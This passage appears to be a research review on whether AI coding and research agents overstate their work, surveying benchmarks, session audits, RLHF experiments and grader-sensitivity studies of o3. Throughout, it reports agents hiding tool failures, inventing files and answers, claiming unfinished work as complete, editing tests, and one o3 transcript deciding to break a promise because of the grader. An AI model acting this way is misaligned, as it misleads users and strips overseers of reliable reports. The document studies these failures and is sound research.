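OverclaimBench does not show whether agents know about the gaps in their work. Agents have less excuse for overstating their work when they have just received an error message. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 200 deliberately obstructed tasks. For example, they disabled the tool for opening a file or asked for a document that did not exist.

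When no tool could open the file, the models gave a definite answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a file with a similar name was in the same folder. In 53.6% of cases, agents answered from this decoy without mentioning the switch. When the document to download did not exist, in 45.0% of cases agents made one up and saved it without any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often created a substitute file too, but it always labelled the file as synthetic.

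Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left little room to report that a file would not open. Guo and colleagues repeated these tasks with three models without the format requirement. The rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. So the required format caused part of the concealment, but much of it remained when the requirement was removed.

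In a separate test, the researchers told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual. The rates fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, 83.3% to 50.0% and 77.5% to 30.0%. The models could evidently recognise many of the failures they had otherwise left out, so ignorance explains only part of the original rates. The models date from 2025, and the percentages apply only to tasks that were impossible to complete as asked.

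### More than a third of ordinary coding reports contain a false or unsupported claim

Designed tests can exaggerate a problem by concentrating on the situations that cause it. Yang and colleagues instead used reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers chose to share. They drew 500 sessions at random and selected one report from each where they could. After excluding reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, they had 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the session up to that point, and another verified the resulting labels.

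The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The count includes both contradicted and unsupported claims, but a claim did not count as unfaithful just because there was no test for it.

This is the best available estimate for everyday coding, but it does not measure overclaiming alone, because an unfaithful claim can also be a wrong explanation of how a program behaves. The sample is also narrow. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026 and that Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses that carry a model label.

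*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, reports a much lower figure for the same collection. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Transluce defines overselling as leading a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence supports. The paper gives a rate only for severe cases, in which the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. An AI judge flagged these cases, and a second AI model then argued against each one before deciding whether to uphold it.

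Much of the gap between 1.8% and 37% arises because the rubric has a severity requirement and Yang and colleagues' definition does not. In one of the rubric's examples of a severe case, a tool for asking the user questions failed 16 times and returned nothing. The agent made up an answer each time and saved the answers as the user's decisions. In an example that was not severe, an agent listed a menu link under "verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login.

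Transluce also checked 3,627 of its own staff's sessions with coding agents and found severe overselling in only 0.1%. The two groups of sessions differ in their users, tasks and models, so the comparison does not show why the rates differ.

### Complaints reveal only the claims that users catch

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 disputed claims. Agents overstated success in 69.3% of them, misreported an observation, such as a count, in 13.3%, gave a faulty technical explanation in 12.4%, and credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version in 8.3%. Some claims belong to more than one category.

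Many of the overstatements accompanied real work. In one session, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged. An evaluator who saw the passing tests would have had good reason to believe the report.

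The 69.3% is a share of disputed claims, so it cannot be used to work out how often agents overstate their work. Yang and colleagues started from reports that Tang and colleagues had classed as inaccurate, and kept only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. The sample therefore has no accurate reports for comparison. It also omits every false claim that the user believed, which would include the most successful overstatements if agents do adjust them to what evaluators will accept.

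Dealing with the claims that users caught took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The average agent time was 12.7 minutes because some cases took far longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. In the audit model, penalties like these discourage overclaiming only where the user is likely to notice.

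The same selection affects the study by Tang and colleagues, which covers 20,574 coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat. Using an AI model, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. In a typical example, an agent says a feature is finished and the developer replies that it still doesn't work. The percentage is a share of the objections, not of all sessions.

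The share of objections that concerned self-reporting problems rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of objections per user message fell. False reports may not have become more common, because their share could also grow if other faults declined faster. When Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant. Part of the overall rise may come from a change in the mix of sessions. Command-line sessions became more common later in the period, and self-reporting problems make up a larger share of objections there.

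*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) examined complaints from a wider range of users. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3% of these cases. This figure depends on how the study defined its categories, because excessive confidence, overly generous self-assessment and passing a check without achieving its purpose had separate categories, although a single misleading report could involve all of them.

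Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users to learn how common each failure is, with 14 to 17 users rating each type. They did not intend the Reddit figures to measure this. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of the surveyed users had experienced it.

The survey also suggests why complaints are a poor guide to overclaiming. People thought the more serious types of failure were also harder to notice, and false accounts of an agent's actions were among these. Stopping before the task was finished ranked among the least serious. Users therefore seem to mind unfinished work less than a false account of it, which suggests that an agent need not lose much approval by honestly reporting partial work if the evaluator knows the facts.

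### An expert user saw the most overselling where checking was hard

In the April 2026 essay published by Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that AI models try to look as if they have done well, possibly at the expense of actually doing well. He saw it mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary software engineering, and where a program could not easily check the result.

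In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model presented keeping the old code as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility.

The theory of approval training predicts that agents will oversell their work where checks are weak. But tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so agents leave more of them unfinished and have more to conceal. Greenblatt's observations do not distinguish between these two explanations.

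When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. This makes it less likely that the model had been unable to tell its work was incomplete, although the question may have prompted it to recheck. The honest answer is consistent with models overstating their work by as much as evaluators will accept, because a direct question suggests that the user is about to check. It is equally consistent with a model that has learned to answer direct questions truthfully but not to volunteer bad news.

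AI reviewers were easier to satisfy. Write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When a reviewer did point out missing work, the agent often made excuses, such as a deadline that did not exist. Agents responded much more readily to a hint from a human user. Tuning overstatement to the evaluator would produce this kind of difference, but Greenblatt did not test it under controlled conditions, and models may instead have learned to give users' instructions more weight.

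All of this comes from one expert's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt points out that he uses AI models in unusual ways that make these problems more common and more visible. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty. Claude Opus 5, a later model, still misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, but those reviews are too different from his projects to show whether his prediction was right.

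### The percentages have different denominators

The published figures range from 1.8% to more than 80%, largely because researchers divide different kinds of events by different totals.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Reviews with an untouched file | False claim of completeness, or no mention of the gap |
| Smyth and colleagues | 54.6% | All reviews | The same |
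| Guo and colleagues | 62.5% | Tasks with an unreadable file | Definite answer with no mention of the failure |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | Randomly sampled work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% | Episodes in which a developer objected | Inaccurate report of the agent's own work |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% | Failures that users described on Reddit | False account of the agent's actions |
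| Transluce | 1.8% | SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling |

The two OverclaimBench figures come from the same runs. The higher one measures how honest agents are once they have left something undone, while the lower one is how often a user should expect a misleading brief from this kind of task.

Yang and colleagues, Transluce, and Tang and colleagues all use SWE-chat, so their findings are not three independent confirmations that coding agents misreport their work. OverclaimBench and the obstructed tasks provide separate evidence, because the researchers built those tasks and ran the agents on them. The 37.2% figure is the most useful starting point for deciding whether to trust an ordinary coding report, because it comes from a random sample and does not depend on anyone having noticed the error.

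## Does training on human approval cause overstatement?

Training on human approval can make a model's false statements more common and more convincing. Researchers have shown this in small models that answer questions, write programs and recommend products. But none of those models was reporting on its own work, so the experiments are only indirect evidence that approval training causes models to overstate their work.

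Measurements of commercial agents can't settle the question either. The agents in OverclaimBench had all been through several kinds of training, and Smyth and colleagues did not test which kind, if any, taught them to overclaim. A controlled test would train two copies of one model identically except for the reward, then compare how they report their work.

### Approval rose while correctness barely changed

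Wen and colleagues came close to such a test. In their main experiment, they trained using only the proxy reward, an automatic imitation of human approval.

The first task was reading comprehension. A model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and write an argument for its choice. The researchers tried two proxies. One was a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

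The second task was programming. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based a proxy on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between true correctness and evaluators' judgments.

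For the final measurements, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
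|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, proxy built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general proxy | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three comparisons. With the proxy built for the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance after retraining. They tried at least as hard as before. The freelancers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the retrained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators became less accurate, including nine of the ten students, although the small sample made that result barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

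Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness. The models then gave more correct answers, and evaluators' false positive rate rose much less than under the proxy rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

For the reading task, however, the control rewarded correctness instead of approval and also ignored the model's argument. The model therefore had no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often marked its answers as unsure. Training with an accurate judge of arguments might have produced a model that was persuasive only when right, but the researchers did not test this.

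### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its invented quotations went from sometimes being nonsensical or irrelevant to supporting its chosen answer. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The retrained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support its answer, and it stopped starting an argument for one answer and finishing with the other, an inconsistency that had made its arguments easier to doubt.

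Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward some passed every one of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. The retrained model was also less likely to make the kind of error evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

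These changes resemble overclaiming but are not quite the same. An invented quotation is a factual hallucination, and the programming model made no claims about its work. The experiment measured how easily people accept wrong work, which is a broader problem than false reports of completed work.

### The reading model could not have known most of the answers

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the reading task.

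The first was that the reward model was not given the story. It scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. An appendix to the original paper does list these inputs for the proxy built for the task.

The other problem was that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often single words) to a few hundred, so the model being trained saw only a fragment of each. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the shortened stories, and it classified about 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model's answers were therefore mostly guesses. On questions with two possible answers, its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% afterwards. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter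 about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the set-up for the general proxy by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy reward, so the model was no longer gaining approval while becoming less correct.

This is strong evidence that the original reading result depends on its set-up, but it doesn't show that the repaired training was free of the problem. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which they defined as a rising proxy reward combined with falling accuracy. But a model can become more accurate overall and also more persuasive when it is wrong. More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong at 72% accuracy. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators,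 so nobody measured whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before.

Chandna and colleagues also made the repairs all at once. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model could not improve, but something else among the repairs stopped accuracy from falling. Each training run took about three days on eight high-end graphics chips, which was too much computing for the team to test the changes one by one. They also did not test the proxy built for the reading task, though they saw no reason it would avoid the same problems.

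Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model lacked the story by design, to imitate real raters, who can't check a long article in the time they have. They added that common training software also shortens texts, and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception.

The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. A manager who approves an audit brief without opening the log is much like a reward model that scores an argument without the story. But the freelancers in the final study did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. An agent auditing 100 files can open all of them, whereas the model in training could not look up what the code had cut. It could seldom do better than guess, so its training rewarded convincing guesses.

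Wen and colleagues hid most of the story from the model during training. Chandna and colleagues either hid the story from both the model and the reward model or showed it to both. The missing experiment would show the whole story to the model and none of it to the reward model, so the model could earn approval either by finding the right answer or by arguing well for a wrong one.

### The programming result is harder to dismiss

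The programming task had milder versions of these faults. According to Chandna and colleagues, the experiment's code truncated about 35% of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A model might write denser code to stay within that limit, which could partly explain why its programs became harder to read.

Neither fault easily explains why wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests. The proxy rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. A model that learned to handle simple inputs would pass both, even if its programs failed on difficult inputs. Training on the full set of tests largely avoided the problem, and evaluators' confidence in those programs was also better calibrated. The programming result is the best evidence in the paper that training with a shallow check can lead a model to produce work that looks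 finished to people who use similar checks.

The result is still narrow, since it comes from ten student evaluators and one model with 7 billion parameters, which was small in 2024 and is now far behind current systems. The training reward used the researchers' two-test rule in place of any person's approval. A developer with 34 tests would also have little reason to train on only two, although most real software has nothing close to a complete set of tests.

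### A shopping assistant learned to say yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied statements that are closer to overclaims, because the model was given the relevant facts. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

In their experiment, an AI assistant helps a shopper choose between three products. The shopper can see only the prices. The assistant also has a table of features, which may be incomplete. The researchers took the cheapest product and varied what the table said about the feature the shopper wanted, then compared a model before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction. These are the results for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

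| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, as they were in the test, the table confirmed 73% of the assistant's positive claims before RLHF but only 39% after. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

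The model did not seem to have lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions about the products and recording the probability it gave each answer. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it makes the statement. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. This suggests that the model became less committed to reporting what it believed, although answers to multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to what a model believes.

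RLHF also increased misleading statements that were literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a statistical model of how well shoppers' choices turned out, the estimated harm from such a statement also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from an unverified claim stayed roughly the same. Counting only explicit falsehoods would therefore have missed the most harmful change.

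This experiment is better evidence than the reading task that approval training can lead a model to make claims that the facts it has don't support. The assistant could have said that the feature was missing or unknown, and before RLHF it usually did. But the experiment had no control group trained on a more accurate reward, so it can't show how much of the change came from rewarding immediate satisfaction in particular.

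The effects were also much weaker outside the shopping task. In a separate set of conversations with 100 kinds of AI assistant, the four types of misleading language the researchers tracked rose by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shopping task. On political questions, they rose by about 4 to 10%. Misleading language learned from shoppers' ratings may therefore carry over only weakly to a task as different as writing an audit brief.

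Training made the model much less truthful, but its claims still partly depended on whether they were true. The shopper can't check the feature in any of the table's three cases, so a model that considered only what the shopper would believe should claim it equally often in all three. The retrained model claimed it less often when it knew the claim was false.

### OpenAI blames fallible graders for some false claims

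OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives one of the few first-hand accounts of a commercial model. It acknowledges that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks it had not, or invented past experiences.

Outright overclaims were common when the task was impossible. In OpenAI's tests, o3 responded deceptively in 47% of coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, in 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools, and to 87% of questions about a missing image.

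OpenAI says reinforcement learning can teach models to "trick" fallible graders because attempts that look successful earn a high reward, even when a model's internal reasoning shows that it is uncertain. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, an outside commentary, suggests more specifically that if training occasionally rewarded a made-up tool call as if it were real and successful, the model would have learned to make up more of them.

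OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its diagnosis deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But in the card, OpenAI says only that models "may" learn such behaviour, and it lists deceptive text in the original training data as another possible source. The card includes no comparison between o3 and a version trained under better graders. GPT-5's reasoning model, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure, was less deceptive in these tests, but it differed from o3 in many other ways. The graders may also have been programs or AI judges, so the diagnosis is better evidence about fallible evaluators in general than about human approval.

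A study of partly trained versions of o3 gives the diagnosis some support. Højmark and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning went on, these versions increasingly favored what they predicted a grader would reward over what users or developers wanted.

### Comparing training stages gives conflicting answers

Several studies from 2026 compare models at different stages of training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports the largest change. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.78% in base models, which have learned only to predict text, to 56.66% at the final stage of training.

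Asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate of base models from 9.04% to 0.77%, but raised the rate of models with further training from 34.18% to 73.70%. Much of this difference arose because the further-trained models cited more sources when asked, which gave them more chances to invent one. An evaluator that rewarded citations without looking them up would favour this behaviour.

However, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out, researchers in this kind of study observe a series of training stages without changing the reward at any of them. Later stages may also include imitation of example answers, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and training in chat formats, any of which could affect how often a model cites.

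*Stick to What You Know* (2026) found the opposite trend in OLMo 3, a model whose developers published copies from several stages of training. Training on preferences between answers increased the number of claims supported by evidence and made the model decline to answer more often. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then raised the proportion of supported claims further. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. Its effect presumably depends on whether the preferred answers were the accurate ones.

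Differences between finished models are even harder to attribute to training. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real requests from scientists, the share of assessments marked as overclaiming ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models. GPT-5.6-luna had one of the lowest rates, 9.7%, compared with 32.6% for Claude Opus 5. But on OverclaimBench, Opus 5 was the most candid about unfinished reviews and GPT-5.6-luna the least. A ranking that changes this much with the task can't show which company's training produces more honest models.

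### Changing the judge changes what the model learns

Experiments that vary the evaluator give better evidence about causes. The 2026 experiments mostly use AI judges, so they test training on approval in general rather than human approval specifically.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes training a model on medical questions graded with rubrics. A weak AI judge had a false positive rate of only 10.3% when compared with a panel of stronger models. But as training with the weak judge went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65%, while training with a strong judge showed no such trend.

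A false positive rate measured before training can greatly understate the problem, because training favours whatever outputs the judge wrongly accepts. Even after training with the strong judge, though, other AI judges that did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, because the rubric had left out things that mattered.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compared models trained with different AI judges on factual questions that they could either answer or decline. On new questions, a model was more willing to answer when its own judge would have accepted the wrong answer and the other judge would not. The effect was 0.15 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.24) and appeared in 18 of 20 pairs of judges.

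That is close to the clean test described at the start. It suggests that a model can learn its judge's blind spots and apply them to new questions without being told who is judging. But giving a wrong answer instead of declining differs from claiming to have read 100 files, and a choice between answering and declining can't show how large a false claim a model would make.

### Blind evaluators or easy tasks?

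Suppose that training does cause agents to overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen, and each calls for a different remedy.

Evaluators may be unable to tell whether work was completed or only claimed to be. In that case, a brief that falsely claims a full review outscores one that admits a gap, and training directly rewards false claims. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent satisfies the measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. Lang and colleagues analyse this situation in their theory of evaluators with partial information.

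Training tasks that were too easy could also produce the habit of sounding finished. Suppose a company trained an agent on 1,000 audits of five files each, and the agent always read all five before reporting a complete review. Every report was true, so checking the logs would not have changed the scores. But "do the whole review, then report it" and "report a complete review" earned identical rewards, so the agent could have learned either rule. Learning the second would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere, such as on an audit of 100 files.

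The wrong programs that Wen and colleagues studied fit the first explanation, since training repeatedly rewarded programs that failed most of the benchmark's tests. OpenAI's account of o3 also fits it. Neither rules out the second explanation for the agents in OverclaimBench, whose tasks were long but entirely feasible. The second explanation also doesn't depend on human approval, because an agent trained only on short tasks with perfect automatic checks could develop the same habit.

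Many developers also give one reward for an entire task. If an agent writes a program that passes its tests and then falsely says it also checked the documentation, the reward for the program reinforces the false claim too, even if the evaluator never read it. Smyth and colleagues note that this doesn't in itself favour overclaiming, because the same process would reinforce an honest claim.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training four copies of one model on file reviews. Two copies would get short reviews that they always finish, and two would get long reviews that they often leave unfinished. In each pair, one copy's evaluator would read only the report, and the other's would compare the report with the log and penalise false claims and undisclosed gaps. All four copies and the original model would then do the same new set of long reviews. The table shows what each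 explanation predicts, relative to the original model.

| Training | If blind evaluators are the cause | If easy tasks are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews, evaluator reads only the report | Little change | More misleading reports |
| Short reviews, evaluator checks the log | Little change | More misleading reports |
| Long reviews, evaluator reads only the report | More misleading reports | Little change |
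| Long reviews, evaluator checks the log | Fewer misleading reports | Fewer misleading reports |

The copy trained on short reviews by an evaluator who checks the log is the most informative. It would never have earned a reward for a false report, so learning to fool the evaluator could not explain any increase in its misleading reports. If both explanations are partly right, misleading reports would increase in the first three rows. The bottom row would show the same result under either explanation, so even if combining difficult tasks with rewards for honesty fixes the problem, that would not show what originally caused it.

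Developers could look for evidence in their records of past training, without training a new model. For tasks that an agent left unfinished, they could compare the rewards for reports that admitted the gap with those for reports that hid it. If the misleading reports scored higher, the evaluators were teaching the agent to overclaim. If the agent finished almost every task, easy tasks would be the more likely explanation for its overclaiming.

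## Do models change their claims to suit the evaluator?

Models can change their behaviour to suit an evaluator, and in one training run they became much more likely to do so. But no published experiment appears to have measured whether models adjust how much they claim about their own work to match what an evaluator will accept without checking. Existing experiments measure related things, such as stated confidence, broken promises and false reports under pressure.

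### The ideal test would freeze the work and change the evaluator

Suppose researchers save the trajectory of an agent that opened 60 of the 100 files in the billing audit. They have the same model write the brief, including the number of files reviewed, many times from that trajectory, and change only a sentence about the reader. In some runs, the reader is a manager who never looks at the log and thinks an agent could get through about 70 files in the time allowed. In others, the manager thinks it could get through 90. In the rest, the reader is a program that compares the brief with the log. The researchers then repeat the experiment with a trajectory in which the agent opened only 30 files.

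A model that adjusts its overstatement to the evaluator would claim just under 70 files to one manager and just under 90 to the other, whichever trajectory it was reporting on, and would tell the program the truth. If its claims varied with neither the work nor the reader, a habit of sounding finished would be the better explanation. Smyth and colleagues found a flat rate of completeness claims, which did not rule out either explanation.

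This test would need only about 36 briefs per reader to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 10 files, if a model's claims to one reader have a standard deviation of 15 files.

Interpreting the result would be harder, because almost any change to a prompt can change a report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) used a script to hold an agent's progress fixed, then changed whether the agent could continue and who was responsible for the task. False reports of completion rose in all nine deployments, by 9.2 to 87.6 percentage points, although the evaluator stayed the same. Some models may have used "completed" to mean that nothing was left for them to do. A test of whether models tailor their claims to the evaluator therefore needs a control sentence that changes something irrelevant about the reader, such as the manager's department. The test must also avoid hinting at what to write.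 A direct question about unfinished work, like Greenblatt's, would give such a hint.

Researchers could also train one copy of a model with an evaluator that accepts claims of up to 70 files and another copy with an evaluator that accepts up to 90, then give both the same neutral prompt. If the second copy claimed about 20 more files than the first, that would show that training had fitted the claims to the limit.

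### The closest experiment measured confidence

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six agents that each contribute evidence or a diagnosis and state how likely it is to be relevant. A coordinator selects the contributions with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the agent for a new confidence figure under different rewards. They used a neutral repeat of the question to control for ordinary variation.

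When agents gained only from being selected, their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.218 higher than in the neutral repeat, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a score for accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

The accuracy score fails because small exaggerations cost very little. If an agent overstates its confidence by d, it loses ηd² on average, where η is the weight of the accuracy score. If the exaggeration gets it selected, it gains a benefit b. Exaggerating therefore pays whenever

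b > ηd²

With η = 1, an agent 0.1 short of the cutoff loses only 0.01 by closing the gap. In another experiment, a tool showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report. With the accuracy score in place, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, but only 2.1% did when the researchers also cancelled out the benefit of selection.

This is good evidence that models inflate a number when the evidence stays fixed and only the reward changes. But the cutoff was a minimum that agents had to beat, whereas a plausibility threshold is the most an evaluator will believe. The crossing rate also doesn't show whether agents stopped just past the cutoff or went far beyond it. And an agent's confidence in its contribution is a prediction, so an evaluator can't check it against a log, as they could a claim to have read 100 files.

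### Announced audits matter most when the payoffs are explicit

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the audit. Five commercial models answered questions and then scored how much each part of the input had influenced their answers. An auditor could check a part's score by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changed.

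The researchers described one of two auditing rules to each model and offered it a menu of reports, including an honest one and one that called nothing important. Under the first rule, the auditor concentrated on the parts that the model had called important. Each check was noisy, so even an honest score lost some points when checked, and a model could avoid the loss by calling nothing important. Under the second rule, the chance of a check did not depend on the report, and the honest report earned the most points.

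When the menu listed the expected payoff of each report, models switched almost every time to the report with the highest payoff. When they saw only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. In repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, but not consistently enough to show that they were working out the best report.

Two studies of simulated markets also found that models change their claims only when the consequences are visible to them or affect them directly. In Yu's *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models wrote product listings as merchants. They fabricated freely when lying carried no penalty, and much less once it reduced their sales. A placebo that gave them the same occasions to reflect, but no penalty, did not account for the change. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), model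 sellers knew better than their customers which service the customers needed. They were dishonest by default, but they did not adjust their strategy to what customers could verify.

If this pattern holds for work reports, telling an agent that someone will check the log may change its claims less than incentive theory predicts. Training with many rounds of such checks would expose the agent to the consequences directly, so training is more likely than a prompt to make it adjust its claims to suit the evaluator.

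### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more closely

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents, all set in a world where the grader had a particular preference. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise it as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The documents covered what the grader and others wanted but never how AI models behaved, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

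Each comparison used two copies of a model. One copy learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The preferences need to conflict because a model that learns only the grader's preference may treat it as its developers' preference too. If each copy does what it learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over its developers'.

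The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at successive points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They began with harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European law. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew as training went on, while the balance among the other three changed little. Better absorption of the documents probably doesn't explain this growth, because it should also have widened the differences among the other three.

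They then tested honesty in the earliest and latest versions. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
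| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the fine-tuning, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring completion. In one transcript from the other copy, the model considered admitting that it could not complete the task, reasoned that the grader's tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap between the early and late versions.

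The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. It identified the right target in most tests, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style preference, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating copy. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore make it more sensitive to graders in general.

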